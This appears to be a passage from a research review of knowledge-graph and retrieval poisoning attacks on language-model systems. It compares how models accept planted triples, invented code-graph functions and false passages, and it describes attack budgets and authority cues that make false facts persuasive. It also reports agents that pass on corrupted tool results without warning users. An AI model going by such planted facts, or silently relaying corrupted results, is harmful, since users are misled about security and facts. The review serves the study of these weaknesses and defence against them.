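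Almost all of the 0.231 came from memory, since F1 was 0.551 on questions the model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. Scores also varied widely between models. GPT-5 scored 0.387 with the wrong facts and 0.334 with none, although the prompts weren't identical. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with the wrong facts. The paper rightly says that this isn't a poisoning test, because facts about another subject don't compete with the true answer. A planted triple offers a competing answer, which a model restricted to the supplied facts could give when it would otherwise have declined.

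### False facts that don't answer the question

Models are much better at ignoring false facts that don't offer a plausible answer. Guo and colleagues used a GPT model to write 30 irrelevant or incorrect paths and added them to RoG's evidence. RoG's F1 fell only from 70.8% to 68.8% on WebQSP and from 55.0% to 53.7% on CWQ. The share of questions with at least one correct answer fell by about one point on each dataset.

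The insertion attack, with fewer false triples, cut the same system's F1 on WebQSP almost in half. Both experiments used RoG's tuned model, so the large difference in results probably comes from the content of the added triples. The 30 noise paths, unlike the inserted triples, were not designed to lead to a plausible answer along a path that RoG was likely to follow. The model seems to filter by relevance much more than by truth, so a test with random errors can make a system look safe when it is vulnerable to a few well-chosen errors.

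Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) had earlier found something similar in models that answer multiple-choice questions. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, they trained two such models with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, and then altered every edge of the graph without retraining the models. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, MHGRN, on two sets of questions. The other model showed much the same pattern.

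| Graph | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a graph | 62.0% | 53.4% |
| Original graph | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Relations swapped between edges | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| Edges attached to other entities | 67.0% | 52.2% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Relations replaced by a program trained to preserve accuracy | 67.7% | 55.5% |

Scrambling every fact hardly changed accuracy on OpenBookQA. Raman and colleagues suggest that such models can be robust to noisy graphs, but the model did almost as well when they deleted all but ten edges, so it can't have been reading the facts and rejecting the false ones. When the researchers replaced the graph's contribution with zeros, accuracy was still 66.4%, compared with 62.0% for the model without a graph. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the facts, perhaps the way the researchers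 trained the combined model.

On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the simple scrambling methods removed the whole benefit of the graph, so the model had been using at least some of what the facts contained. Accuracy did not fall far below the level without a graph, probably because random errors don't push the model towards one particular wrong answer.

Both models combined the graph with BERT, a 2018 text model that doesn't write answers, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The OpenBookQA result is still a useful warning, because a model can resist false facts by ignoring the graph, but it will then ignore useful facts too.

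### True corrections look like errors too

Croatia replaced the kuna with the euro in January 2023. If a model was trained before then, a triple listing the euro as Croatia's currency conflicts with its memory, just as a planted triple listing the franc as France's currency would. If the model rejects triples that contradict what it learned, it will reject both, and users will lose the up-to-date facts the graph was meant to provide. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) divides much of the work on such conflicts into methods that favour the evidence and methods that favour memory, and concludes that current methods still tend to favour one over the other.

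Pham and Tran show with a short calculation why neither side can always win. They score a system by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so that declining to answer counts as zero. Let π be the share of questions for which the graph's answer is true, S(1) the system's score on those questions, and S(0) its score when the graph is false. A system with a fixed rule then has the overall score

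S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

A system's average score changes in a straight line with π, the share of the graph's answers that are true. With Qwen, a method that follows its graph typically scores about 70 when the graph is right and −60 when it is wrong. Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory, scored 40 and −8. The two lines cross at about 63%, so following the graph is better when π is above that and relying on memory is better when it is below. Someone who knew π could pick the better rule each time, which a system with one fixed rule can't do.

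Public and company graphs are presumably right far more often than that. If 99% of the graph's answers were true, the first system would score about 69 and the second about 40, so distrusting the graph in general would lose many more correct answers than it gained. But an attacker chooses which question to target, and the graph may be almost certain to give a false answer to that question even though it is very reliable overall.

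A system that handles each conflict separately has to work out whether the graph or the model is right, and detecting the conflict isn't enough to tell. AdaCAD, one of the methods Pham and Tran tested, measures how much the evidence changes the model's predictions and pushes the model further towards the evidence when the change is large. With false graphs, this measure averaged 0.375 when Llama knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

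AdaCAD raised Llama's score from 55.7 to 66.8 when the graph was true, the best result of any method tested on Llama. But it was one of the worst methods when the graph was false, raising the share of wrong answers from about 20% to 70% on questions Llama could already answer correctly.

Pham and Tran's system combines the model's notes with a user-supplied estimate of π. With Qwen it scored 45.3 overall, against 29.4 for the best existing method. When they mixed true and false graphs in different proportions, it roughly matched or beat the best existing method at every proportion, by up to 26 points, but in that test they gave it the true value of π. The calculation also assumes that false graphs look much the same whatever their share. An attacker can break this assumption by choosing false answers that the model is especially likely to accept. Zhao and colleagues plan a stronger attack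 of this kind, with planted triples that fit better with the model's knowledge.

The model's memory is also an unreliable check on false triples. Without a graph, Qwen answered 43.4% of the questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly, and the questions were mostly about facts from a public database. Pham and Tran found that their system's gains disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. A company's private graph consists largely of facts the model doesn't know, such as which supplier makes a certain part, so the model would have little or nothing to check a planted triple against.

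## Whether models trust graph facts more than text

When a model can't check a fact against its memory, it has to judge the fact by its appearance and source. Several researchers argue that models trust graphs more than text, but they don't all mean the same thing by this.

A false claim, such as that Manchester, Massachusetts, is in the United Kingdom, could reach a model as a triple or as a sentence. It could come from a database the model has queried, or a user could paste it into the prompt. It could appear alone or next to a passage that gives the true location. Any of these differences could affect whether the model accepts the claim, and an experiment that changes two of them at once can't show which one mattered.

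### Nine models and one invented safeguard

The most striking results are about database tools and come from *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' study of a large code graph. The graph records information such as which function calls which, so an agent can use it to check a program's security without reading all the code.

The main test concerned SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them. Programs can prevent this by cleaning the input first. The researchers planted a chain of three functions that receive a user's request, clean it and query the database, in that order. The cleaning function didn't exist in the real code. Before they planted the chain, the agent found nothing and said it couldn't confirm that anything cleaned the input.

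Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were given a tool for querying the graph and asked 30 times each whether the code prevented SQL injection. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim. In a second test, with a planted package presented as the latest version of a software library, the models accepted the false claim in all 270 trials.

In the 269 trials, every model got the same question about the same planted functions 30 times. The result therefore measures how consistently the models answer that one question, not how often they would accept other false claims. In the main test, the tool ignored the model's query and returned a fixed result, so the graph's 42 million nodes weren't used. When the researchers repeated the test with a live database, the results were the same.

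A model could also reasonably answer "yes." It was told to consult the graph and answer yes or no with a brief justification, and the graph was its only evidence because it can't have learned which functions exist in a company's private code. The test therefore shows how much models rely on a graph when they have nothing to compare it with. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues didn't test human security analysts and acknowledge that people might trust the same results.

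### When models were less trusting

Acceptance was lower under stricter scoring, with a different question, and when the planted entries looked suspicious.

Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 replies accepted the claim but added caveats, and the researchers counted them as acceptances. Counting only replies without caveats would lower its acceptance rate to 80% and leave the other eight models at 100%.

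The wording of the question mattered much more. When the researchers asked three models for a general analysis of the function's security, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim in 3% of trials, GPT-5-mini in 7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55%. The models mostly hedged, but hedging doesn't show that they recognised the fabrication. A reply could mention the invented cleaning function as a good sign without concluding that the code was safe, and that might still mislead a developer. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues say that people most commonly use such agents by asking yes-or-no questions, but they give no usage data.

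They also varied the attacker's skill. The table shows how often three models accepted the claim, first through the tool and then as pasted text.

| Planted entry | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious name | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Reasonable name, but with a clue such as the wrong file type | 32% / 0% | 30% / 0% | 15% / 0% |
| Correct naming and a mention of recognised security guidance | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
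| Invented code reviews, audits and security tests as well | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

(The paper says the tool figures use the strict scoring, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's 100% in the third row is the lenient figure. The strict one was 80%.)

The models evidently responded to signs of fabrication, since attacks that used a crude name failed every time. But the attacker controls the names and file types, and plausible ones were enough for all three models to accept the false facts when they came through the tool.

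Models were also good at resisting visibly dangerous content. The researchers planted examples of insecure code, such as code that skips the check of a website's identity, and presented them as the company's usual practice. Three models were tested ten times each, and each accepted the examples in 0% to 20% of its trials. General programming knowledge helps here because skipping that check is unsafe in any company's code, but a model can't use that knowledge to tell whether a sensible cleaning function actually exists.

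### Pasted text and tool results

The study compared how often models accepted the claim as pasted text and as a tool result. GPT-4o accepted it in every trial in both cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in 97% of trials as pasted text and 100% as a tool result. GPT-5.1 went from 0% as pasted text to 100% as a tool result. It also reached 100% when the researchers wrote the tool's reply into the conversation themselves, so the effect doesn't depend on the model having made the query.

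Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues highlight GPT-5.1, but their other results show similar gaps. They tested eight of the nine models with both pasted text (20 or 30 trials) and the tool (30 trials).

| Model | Pasted text | Tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 100% |
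| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 100% |

Four models behaved almost identically whether the false claim was pasted into the prompt or came from the graph. The other four rarely or never accepted it in the prompt but always accepted it from the graph. A company that tests its agent by pasting false facts into a prompt could therefore greatly overestimate how well the agent resists false facts in a graph.

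This evidence concerns how a fact is delivered to the model and doesn't show whether the model trusts graphs more than text. In both versions, the researchers described the same chain of functions and told the model that it came from a code knowledge graph. Neither version presented the chain as a passage from a document. If the tool had returned a page from the company's technical manual, GPT-5.1 might have accepted it just as readily.

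The comparison also doesn't completely isolate the effect of the channel, because the wording and layout changed too. For the pasted version, the researchers wrote the chain out in a line of text and asked for a judgment based on it. For the tool version, they told the model to check the graph, and the model then read structured data with notes about security.

The naming of the planted functions suggests that such differences can matter a great deal. The researchers originally gave the functions a prefix that marked them as part of a security test, to make cleaning up easier. GPT-5.1 accepted the pasted claim in 100% of trials with this prefix and in none without it. Claude Opus 4.6 changed in the same way, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 100% to 20%. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues call the prefix a minor cue for scepticism, but by their own figures no model accepted the claim less often with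 it. Since one prefix can move GPT-5.1 from 0% to 100%, its score for pasted text is weak evidence of how it treats pasted text in general.

The researchers also ran a more careful experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They varied four things independently: whether the data came as a user message or a tool result, whether it was plain text or JSON (a format with labelled fields), whether a description of the data's structure came with it, and which general instructions the model had. They ran ten trials of each of the 16 combinations.

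The model accepted the claim in all 80 trials with a user message, all 40 with a JSON tool result, and 30 of the 40 with a plain-text tool result. For this model, then, JSON tool results were no more convincing than user messages, and plain-text ones were less convincing. The paper attributes 62.9% of the variation to the combination of tool and JSON, but its published shares add up to about 200%, which isn't possible in a balanced experiment like this one. Recalculating that share from the acceptance rates gives about 16%.

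Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models whose results hardly differed between pasted text and the tool. The same experiment on GPT-5.1 would be much more informative, because it could show whether that model's large gap comes from the tool message, the format or the instructions.

Agents also rely too much on tools unrelated to knowledge graphs. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) studies corrupted results from web searches, other language models and programs that run code. Agents sometimes questioned a result, and even mentioned the correct value, but still gave the corrupted answer without warning the user. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) kept the agent's prompt and procedure the same and varied whether the tool's feedback was accurate, misleading or absent. Persistent misleading feedback could leave the agent worse off than no feedback.

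More capable models aren't necessarily more critical of their tools. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents access to a graph neural network, a program trained to make predictions about the nodes of a graph. The agents adopted its output wholesale, and stronger models did so more completely. This is a reason not to assume that better models will solve the problem, although the output was a prediction rather than a stored fact, so the result doesn't show how the same agents would treat a planted triple.

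A source's name may also matter. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models with conflicting claims from different sources and found that they favored the sources in a consistent order. Models may therefore trust facts more when they are labeled as coming from a "knowledge graph", whatever form the facts take. *Oracle Poisoning* doesn't show whether the label has this effect, because it mentioned the graph in both versions.

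### The same information as triples and as text

A triple might be more persuasive than a sentence simply because it is easier to use. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (Dai, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tested this with true facts. Each model answered questions from either a document written by people or a shuffled list of triples that people had annotated from it. Some questions were about general subjects and others about chemicals, genes and diseases.

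All five models did better with triples, in both subject areas and at every number of hops. On general one-hop questions, GPT-4 gave the exact answer 75% of the time with triples and 59% with the document. On three-hop questions, the scores were 25% and 18%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra words in a document distract the model, and that it has to combine information from different sentences.

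The test somewhat favoured triples because the researchers generated the questions from them. A question about where someone was born would match a triple with the relation *place of birth*, while the document might mention the birthplace only in passing. Text containing only the relevant sentences might have worked just as well as the triples.

These results also don't show that models trust triples more than text. A planted triple may be more likely to affect the answer because facts are easier to find in triples, even if the model gives them no special authority. The attacker would get the same result either way, but the remedy might differ. Clearer documents could help if the true text is hard to read, but not if the model gives triples more weight because they look official.

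The experiment by Amamou and colleagues comes closer to testing false facts as both graphs and text. GPT-4o-mini did much worse with graphs extracted from false documents than with the documents themselves, but extraction may have changed the content as well as the form. The GRACE questions that Pham and Tran used can't show whether models trust graph facts more than text either, because GRACE never presents the same facts in text form.

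### When a passage contradicts the graph

The best evidence comes from experiments that show a model two conflicting claims, one as triples and the other as text. The two main studies reach nearly opposite conclusions.

In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 4,000 claims, each with three rival claims about the same subject and a passage to support each one. GPT-4o-mini turned some of the passages into triples, tables or infoboxes (the boxes of key facts on Wikipedia pages). The researchers chose the format and order at random. To reduce the influence of memory, they also asked each model every question 16 times without evidence and kept only the questions for which it never gave the factual claim.

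When ten models had to choose between triples and a passage with the same number of facts, they favoured the passage. Among replies that supported only one claim, about 34% supported the claim in the triples. This share ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 39% for Qwen3-32B. Most of the models were small, but GPT-4o-mini was close to the average, at 33%.

The models also chose the triples more often as the number of triples increased from four to eight to twelve. They chose them less often when the triples had damaged brackets and separators, even though the facts were unchanged. A passage can contain quotations and emphatic wording that a list of triples leaves out, which may explain part of the preference for text.

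Liu and colleagues found that models were less likely to point out a disagreement between two claims when the claims came in different forms. GPT-4o-mini mentioned both claims in 42% of its replies when both were passages, but in only 16% when one was a set of triples. If a company gives a model both a graph and documents so that it can compare them, the model may therefore often mention only one claim when they disagree.

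*Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that models preferred triples instead. Its lead researcher, Tianzhe Zhao, also led *RAG Safety*. The team built a benchmark, ConflictQA, from WebQSP and CWQ, with 802 one-hop and 430 multi-hop questions. To create false evidence, they replaced the correct answer in a triple with a plausible wrong one, then had GPT-4o write an encyclopedia-style passage from the false triple. The same false fact therefore appears in one version as a triple that conflicts with true text, and in the other as text that conflicts with true triples.

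They told the models that the evidence might contain conflicts, and averaged the results over two orders, triples first and text first. The table shows how many F1 points some of the 12 models lost compared with their scores on consistent, true evidence.

| Model | One hop, false triples | One hop, false text | Multi-hop, false triples | Multi-hop, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 | 9.8 | 27.0 | 20.3 |
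| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.9 | 21.6 | 15.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 18.0 | 14.7 | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.4 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.8 | 23.8 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 29.6 | 21.5 | 8.7 | 33.5 |

On one-hop questions, false triples lowered accuracy more than false text did for all 12 models. GPT-5.1's drop was twice as large with false triples (from 90.2% to 46.7%) as with false text (to 68.5%).

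Zhao and colleagues say that most models show a similar pattern on multi-hop questions, except those that reason step by step before answering, but their figures don't really support this. Eight of the 12 models lost more points from false text than from false triples, including GPT-4o and both Llama models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the same from each. When losses are measured as a share of each model's starting score, five of the nine general models lost more from triples and four lost more from text. All three reasoning models lost more from text by either measure.

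The multi-hop comparison is also less even. The false passages added more than 450 tokens to the evidence, while the false graph facts added only two or three triples. The starting scores also differed, because the correct answer was in the text in one version and in the triples in the other. GPT-5.1, for example, started at 66.9% before the false triples were added and 89.3% before the false text was added. The one-hop results are therefore a better test of whether models prefer triples, although they still compare a short triple with a much longer passage.

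### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, because Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B appear in both studies. Qwen3-8B evidently can favour either form, depending on the task. In the test by Liu and colleagues, it chose triples over text in 38% of its one-sided replies. On ConflictQA's one-hop questions, false triples cut its F1 from 86% to 22%, while false text lowered it only to 76%.

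One likely reason is how directly each piece of evidence answers the question. A typical one-hop question in ConflictQA comes with one or two triples that state the answer and almost nothing else. The true text is usually the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about the answer, and the necessary fact may be only a small part of it. If the fact was missing, GPT-4o rewrote the paragraph slightly to include it. The passages in the other study were written to support a particular claim, so they gave the model much more reason to accept it.

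Facts a model learned in training could also affect its score. Liu and colleagues tried to exclude such facts, but ConflictQA doesn't filter its questions about well-known people and places. When a model can answer from memory, its score depends partly on whether it uses the evidence at all, not only on which form of evidence it uses more often.

Another difference is that ConflictQA allows several answers. One question asks where the person who said "The sky is no longer the limit" died. That person is Richard Nixon. A true triple gives his place of death as New York, and a false passage gives it as Los Angeles. GPT-4o listed both cities when it answered directly. Such an answer gets an F1 of 67%, so a fall in F1 doesn't always mean that a model chose the false source over the true one.

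When the researchers asked GPT-4o to reason step by step about Nixon, it gave only Los Angeles and cited the passage's greater detail. Across the benchmark, this kind of prompt increased exact match for 11 of the 12 models when the triples were false. When the text was false, it helped stronger models such as GPT-5.1 but made weaker ones worse. Zhao and colleagues noticed that when models followed the text, their reasoning often cited its detail. So a model that favors triples when it answers quickly can favor text when it is prompted to reason first.

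They also tried a prompt in which the model first lists every possible answer with an explanation, without saying which source each came from, and then chooses one. On one-hop questions, this raised GPT-4o's F1 from 54.4% to 63.3% when the triples were false, but lowered it from 70.4% to 63.7% when the text was false. The average of the two rose by only about one point. The prompt seems to have made GPT-4o less biased towards triples without making it much better at telling which source was wrong. The prompt helped more on multi-hop questions, where GPT-4o improved by 10 points with false triples and 6 with false text.

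Attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one, don't settle the question either. Dai and colleagues found that two older models gave answer words more attention in triples than in text. But when Liu and colleagues had three models choose between conflicting sources, the models chose the source with less total attention in 82% of cases. The two teams measured attention differently, but the results suggest that a model can give a source a lot of attention without trusting it.

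Access to a second source may do little to expose a planted fact if that source simply omits the fact rather than contradicting it. In a follow-up test in *Oracle Poisoning*, the agent could also search the developers' work records, where the invented cleaning function did not appear. The agent replied that not all code changes appear in such records, and kept its conclusion. Its explanation was reasonable, since most true facts are also missing from most documents.

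### An experiment that would separate the effects

No published attack experiment seems to compare success rates for the same planted fact given to models as a triple and as a sentence. ConflictQA is the closest, but it gives the false evidence directly to the model and reports how often the model was right, not how often it gave the planted answer.

A better test would use several hundred questions, each with one correct answer that the models don't already know. For each question, the researchers would plant the same false fact in two forms, for example (Manchester, contained in, United Kingdom) and "Manchester is in the United Kingdom". The model would get it either from a tool or in the user's message, and either alone or with a true passage that contradicts it. The length, position and description of the source would have to stay the same in all eight combinations.

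For each combination, the researchers would record how often the model gave the planted answer, the true answer, both or neither. They would also need to know how often it gives the planted answer without an attack. If triples led to the planted answer more often than sentences did, both through the tool and in a user's message, the form itself would matter. If the tool led to it more often than a user's message did for both forms, the channel would matter, and rewriting the graph's facts as sentences wouldn't help much.

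Repeating the test with the retriever switched on would also show how often each form reaches the model, which matters to an attacker. A sentence might change the model's answer more often than a triple once retrieved, but be retrieved less often, so it wouldn't necessarily make the more successful attack.

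## How much an attacker must add, in triples and in passages

An attack is more worrying if it needs only a few false facts, because a small change takes less effort and is harder to notice. Most of the attack studies report that a small change is enough, but they measure its size in different ways. Some count what the attacker adds for one question, and others count what the attacker adds to a whole graph. They count triples, nodes, passages or words, and often report the result as a percentage of a total that ranges from a few thousand triples to tens of millions of nodes.

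### Twenty triples as a share of what

Zhao and colleagues allow the attacker 20 false triples per question. These add about 0.5% to the average WebQSP extract, which has 4,228 triples. The same 20 would add 0.000016% to the whole of Freebase, which has around 126 million.

Both percentages describe an attack on one question. In the experiment, each of the 1,628 WebQSP questions had its own extract and planted triples. Planting all of these triples in a single copy of Freebase would add up to 32,560 triples, or about 0.026% of the graph.

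The share of false evidence in what the model reads is a better guide to the likely damage than the share of triples added to the extract. For the question about the languages of Chile, the attacker added half a percent to the extract, but six of the seven chains that RoG then retrieved (86%) were false. This is possible because the attack places its triples where the retriever will look. Twenty random triples did much less harm on WebQSP.

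The other studies' budgets look like this when set against their totals:

| Study | What the attacker adds or changes | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 20 triples per question | 4,228 triples in an average extract | 0.5% |
| Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues | 3 nodes for one false claim | 42 million nodes | 0.000007% |
| Zou and colleagues | 5 passages per question | 2.7 to 8.8 million passages | 0.00006% to 0.0002% |
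| He | 5 passages per question | 850 passages | 0.6% |
| Wen and colleagues, universal attack | 60 words in one article | 134,072 words, by their count | 0.045% |

The attacks can't be ranked by these shares. Five passages make up a far larger share of He's small collection than of Zou and colleagues' millions of texts, yet the attack succeeded much less often there. Collection size matters if genuine material pushes the planted material out of the evidence. In a reproduction of PoisonedRAG that He cites, success fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. But if the planted passages still rank at the top, adding a million unrelated documents lowers the percentage without making the attack less likely to succeed.

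### Why more triples stop helping

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of triples per target answer, using RoG and GCR. More triples generally did more damage and made target answers more likely to appear near the top of the list, but the gains became small beyond four triples per target. Their main experiment used four triples for each of five targets per question, which gives the budget of 20.

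They attribute the levelling off to how little accuracy is left to lose. At four triples per target, RoG already gets very few answer lists exactly right, with exact match down to 8.9% on WebQSP. But two other measures could still have got much worse, since RoG gave at least one correct answer to 76% of the questions and put a target answer first for only 43%.

The explanation fits GCR even less well. Under the standard attack, GCR still got 34.5% of its WebQSP lists exactly right and put a target first for only 14% of the questions, so the attack could have done much more damage. A more likely reason is that GCR passes only ten chains to its second model, however many false chains the graph contains. Once the most convincing false chains are among the ten, adding triples can do little except swap one false chain for another.

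RoG has no such limit of ten, but it follows only a few planned relation paths. For a one-hop question, an attacker can use each relation only once to attach a particular false answer to the topic entity. Extra triples for that answer must use other relations, which RoG may not follow. The first few triples therefore probably use up the relations that RoG follows, so that it doesn't retrieve later ones.

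A second chain to the same answer may add little, even when RoG retrieves it. In the Chile example, two false chains led to German and only one led to Italian, but RoG listed Italian first. One example can't show how RoG weighs repetition in general.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a larger budget could make the attack easier to detect. Their test does not show how few triples an attacker needs to promote a single false answer. That attacker could drop the triples for the other four answers, planting four triples instead of 20. The chosen answer would then face less competition from other false answers, but the true answer would also make up more of the evidence.

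### Three nodes, or one altered entry

*Oracle Poisoning* planted the false claim that a program cleans its users' input by adding three nodes, one for each function in an invented chain. Connecting the nodes in order takes at least two edges, so the chain's size in triples is quite close to the two false triples that Zhao and colleagues' attack uses when it has to invent a bridge.

Three nodes were enough for all nine models when the claim came through the tool. The planted chain had no true evidence to compete with, so the result shows how little an attacker must add to fill a gap in a graph. Overriding a fact that the graph already records correctly could take more.

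Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues planted 19 nodes across five kinds of attack, with three to six for each. Some of the nodes may have been unnecessary. The attack on a software library, for example, used two fake packages and a project that depended on both. One package had a very high version number, and that node alone might have led an agent to name it as the latest version.

A sixth attack added no nodes. The researchers changed three properties of an existing function in the graph, so that it appeared to handle database queries safely, to follow recognised security guidance and to have passed a review by the security team. When given only the altered entry, all three models accepted the claim in every completed trial, with about 30 trials each. When also given the original entry, they accepted the claim in all but one trial. This attack needs permission to edit existing entries, so an attacker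 who can only insert triples, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' study, couldn't carry it out.

The number of nodes mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Pro when the researchers pasted the data into the prompt as text. They ran 30 trials at each budget.

| Planted nodes | Claim accepted from pasted text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 80% |

The increase from one node to three is too large to put down to chance. The increase from three to five, from 16 acceptances to 24, is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Gemini used the tool, it accepted the claim every time with three nodes, so more nodes could not raise the acceptance rate.

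These figures are hard to reconcile with the separate comparison of pasted text and tool results, where the invented chain also had three functions but Gemini accepted the pasted claim in none of its trials. The test prefix on the planted names can't explain the gap, because even with it Gemini accepted the pasted claim in only 3% of trials, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. The figures suggest that more supporting detail can lead a model to accept a claim it would otherwise tend to reject, but they don't establish that Gemini will accept a claim half the time when given three nodes.

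### Counting changed words

Wen and colleagues report the smallest share of changed text. Their universal attack changed 60 words in the article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, which they put at under 0.05% of the text. In *The Little Prince*, it changed 32 words, or 0.03%.

The attack that plants a particular false answer changed more of the text, on average 0.16% of the words in *The Little Prince* and about 0.8% in each of the two Wikipedia articles. The figure of under 0.05% is for the attack that damages answers in general, which doesn't let the attacker control what the system will say.

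These percentages are all too low if the lengths are in characters rather than words, as the one for *The Little Prince* seems to be. At roughly six characters per word, including the space, the article on the war would have about 22,000 words, and 60 changed words would be about 0.3% of it, which is still a small share.

Word counts also don't show how widely the changes are spread. The universal attack chooses a rewrite for each chunk of text, so 60 changed words could mean dozens of small edits across the article. An editor comparing the two versions would see seemingly purposeless changes in many paragraphs. The targeted attack changes more words but concentrates them, and reaches nearly its full success after rewriting three passages. Which attack is easier to notice depends on how people review edits, and Wen and colleagues tested only automatic detectors.

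### Sharing the cost between questions

GRAGPoison, the attack by Liang and colleagues, falsifies a relation that several questions share, so the same planted text can serve all of them. When GPT-4o wrote the texts, one false relation served 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. The table compares the length of GRAGPoison's planted text with that of PoisonedRAG, which needs a separate set of texts for every question. The last column multiplies the first two columns of figures to estimate how much text one false relation requires.

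| Questions | Questions per false relation | GRAGPoison, tokens per question | PoisonedRAG, tokens per question | GRAGPoison, tokens per relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 3.4 | 122 | 148 | about 415 |
| Geography | 3.4 | 105 | 154 | about 355 |
| Medicine | 3.2 | 133 | 165 | about 425 |
| Cybersecurity | 2.3 | 117 | 138 | about 270 |

GRAGPoison used 16% to 32% less text per question than PoisonedRAG. One false relation serves three questions, but the saving is limited because each relation needs so much text. The attacker writes three versions of the false claim and adds five supporting entities, each with its own text. Together, these are about two to three times as long as the five texts PoisonedRAG uses for one question.

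By this estimate, the attacker saves text only when more than two or three questions depend on the same relation. Someone who wants to change a single answer would have to add more text with GRAGPoison than with PoisonedRAG, though they might accept that for its higher success rate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the saving depends on how many relations the target questions share.

The amount of text an attacker must add also depends on which model writes it. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, GRAGPoison used between 37% and 58% less text than PoisonedRAG, partly because Llama wrote longer texts for PoisonedRAG. The paper's introduction gives a reduction of 68%, but neither model achieved this. On the geography questions, GPT-4o's texts for GRAGPoison were 68% as long as those for PoisonedRAG, so the 68% in the introduction may be the share of text that remained, not the reduction.

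An attacker who knows the graph can use fewer tokens. When Liang and colleagues told the attacker which relations each medical question depended on, the attack on Llama took 78 tokens per question instead of 96. Without that information, the attacker may not notice that two questions share a relation and may use tokens on each separately.

GRAGPoison's success rate levels off as the attacker adds more, much as it does in Zhao and colleagues' work. It rose clearly when the number of versions of the false claim went from one to three, but hardly at all after that. Increasing the supporting relations from five to ten raised it by only about one percentage point. Liang and colleagues suggest that once the system retrieves the false relation, further copies of the claim make little difference.

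### From five passages to one

PoisonedRAG's five texts per question were a small fraction of a collection of millions, but they matched the number of passages the system retrieved. The same five texts would be a weaker attack on a system that retrieves 20 passages.

Later attacks, such as CorruptRAG and the one by Chang and colleagues, plant a single text per question. One text can't outnumber the true passages, so its wording has to lead the model to rely on it instead. One way is to claim that the true information is out of date, as the false amendment notices that He tested did.

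An ordinary false passage is less effective on its own. The PoisonedRAG-style attack was tested on LightRAG with one, three and five passages per question, and each larger set included the smaller ones. The figures below are averages over all 150 questions.

| Passages per question | False value replaced the true one | True value missing | Planted share of the sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 37% | 23% |
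| 3 | 16% | 48% | 32% |
| 5 | 24% | 61% | 42% |

LightRAG cited the planted passage in every answer even when there was only one, so adding four more didn't help the attacker reach the model. The additions did almost double the planted share of the cited sources. They didn't displace genuine sources, which rose from three and a half to about seven on average.

Success was still rising at five passages, whereas the gains in Zhao and colleagues' test had become small at four triples per target. This difference fits the explanation that the space available for evidence limits the gains. The system in He's study could give the model 20 passages, so five planted ones left plenty of room. However, the attacker had to write five times as much text to get less than twice as many successes.

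The second column of figures shows that the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. With five passages, the true value was missing from 61% of the answers, but the attacker's value had replaced it in only 24%. Without an attack, LightRAG answered roughly 84% to 90% of the questions correctly, so the attack caused most of the missing values. One passage is therefore fairly effective if the attacker only wants to keep the right value out of the answer, but even five usually fail to put a particular wrong value in its place.

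### Passages against shared relations at the same budget

A thesis by He, dated November 2026, contains the only comparison found that gives a passage attack and a graph attack the same budget on one system. The collection consisted of two official volumes: the merged Approved Documents (the government's guidance on meeting the building regulations) and a manual that explains them. LightRAG split them into 850 chunks and extracted about 12,000 entities and 23,000 relations.

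He wrote the 150 questions from this material and chose a false value for each before the first attack. Most ask for a number, and 93 concern life safety, such as escape routes or guarding at the edge of a roof. He attacked the questions in two halves of 75, keeping questions about related provisions in the same half, so that he could use the other half to check whether an attack affected questions it did not target.

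Both attacks could use five passages per question. Before running them, he predicted that the graph attack would succeed more often. He reasoned that a graph gives some protection against planted passages and that an attack designed for graphs overcomes it. Under the strict scoring rule described earlier, none of the 450 answers from the unaltered collection counted as a success, so ordinary mistakes don't explain the results.

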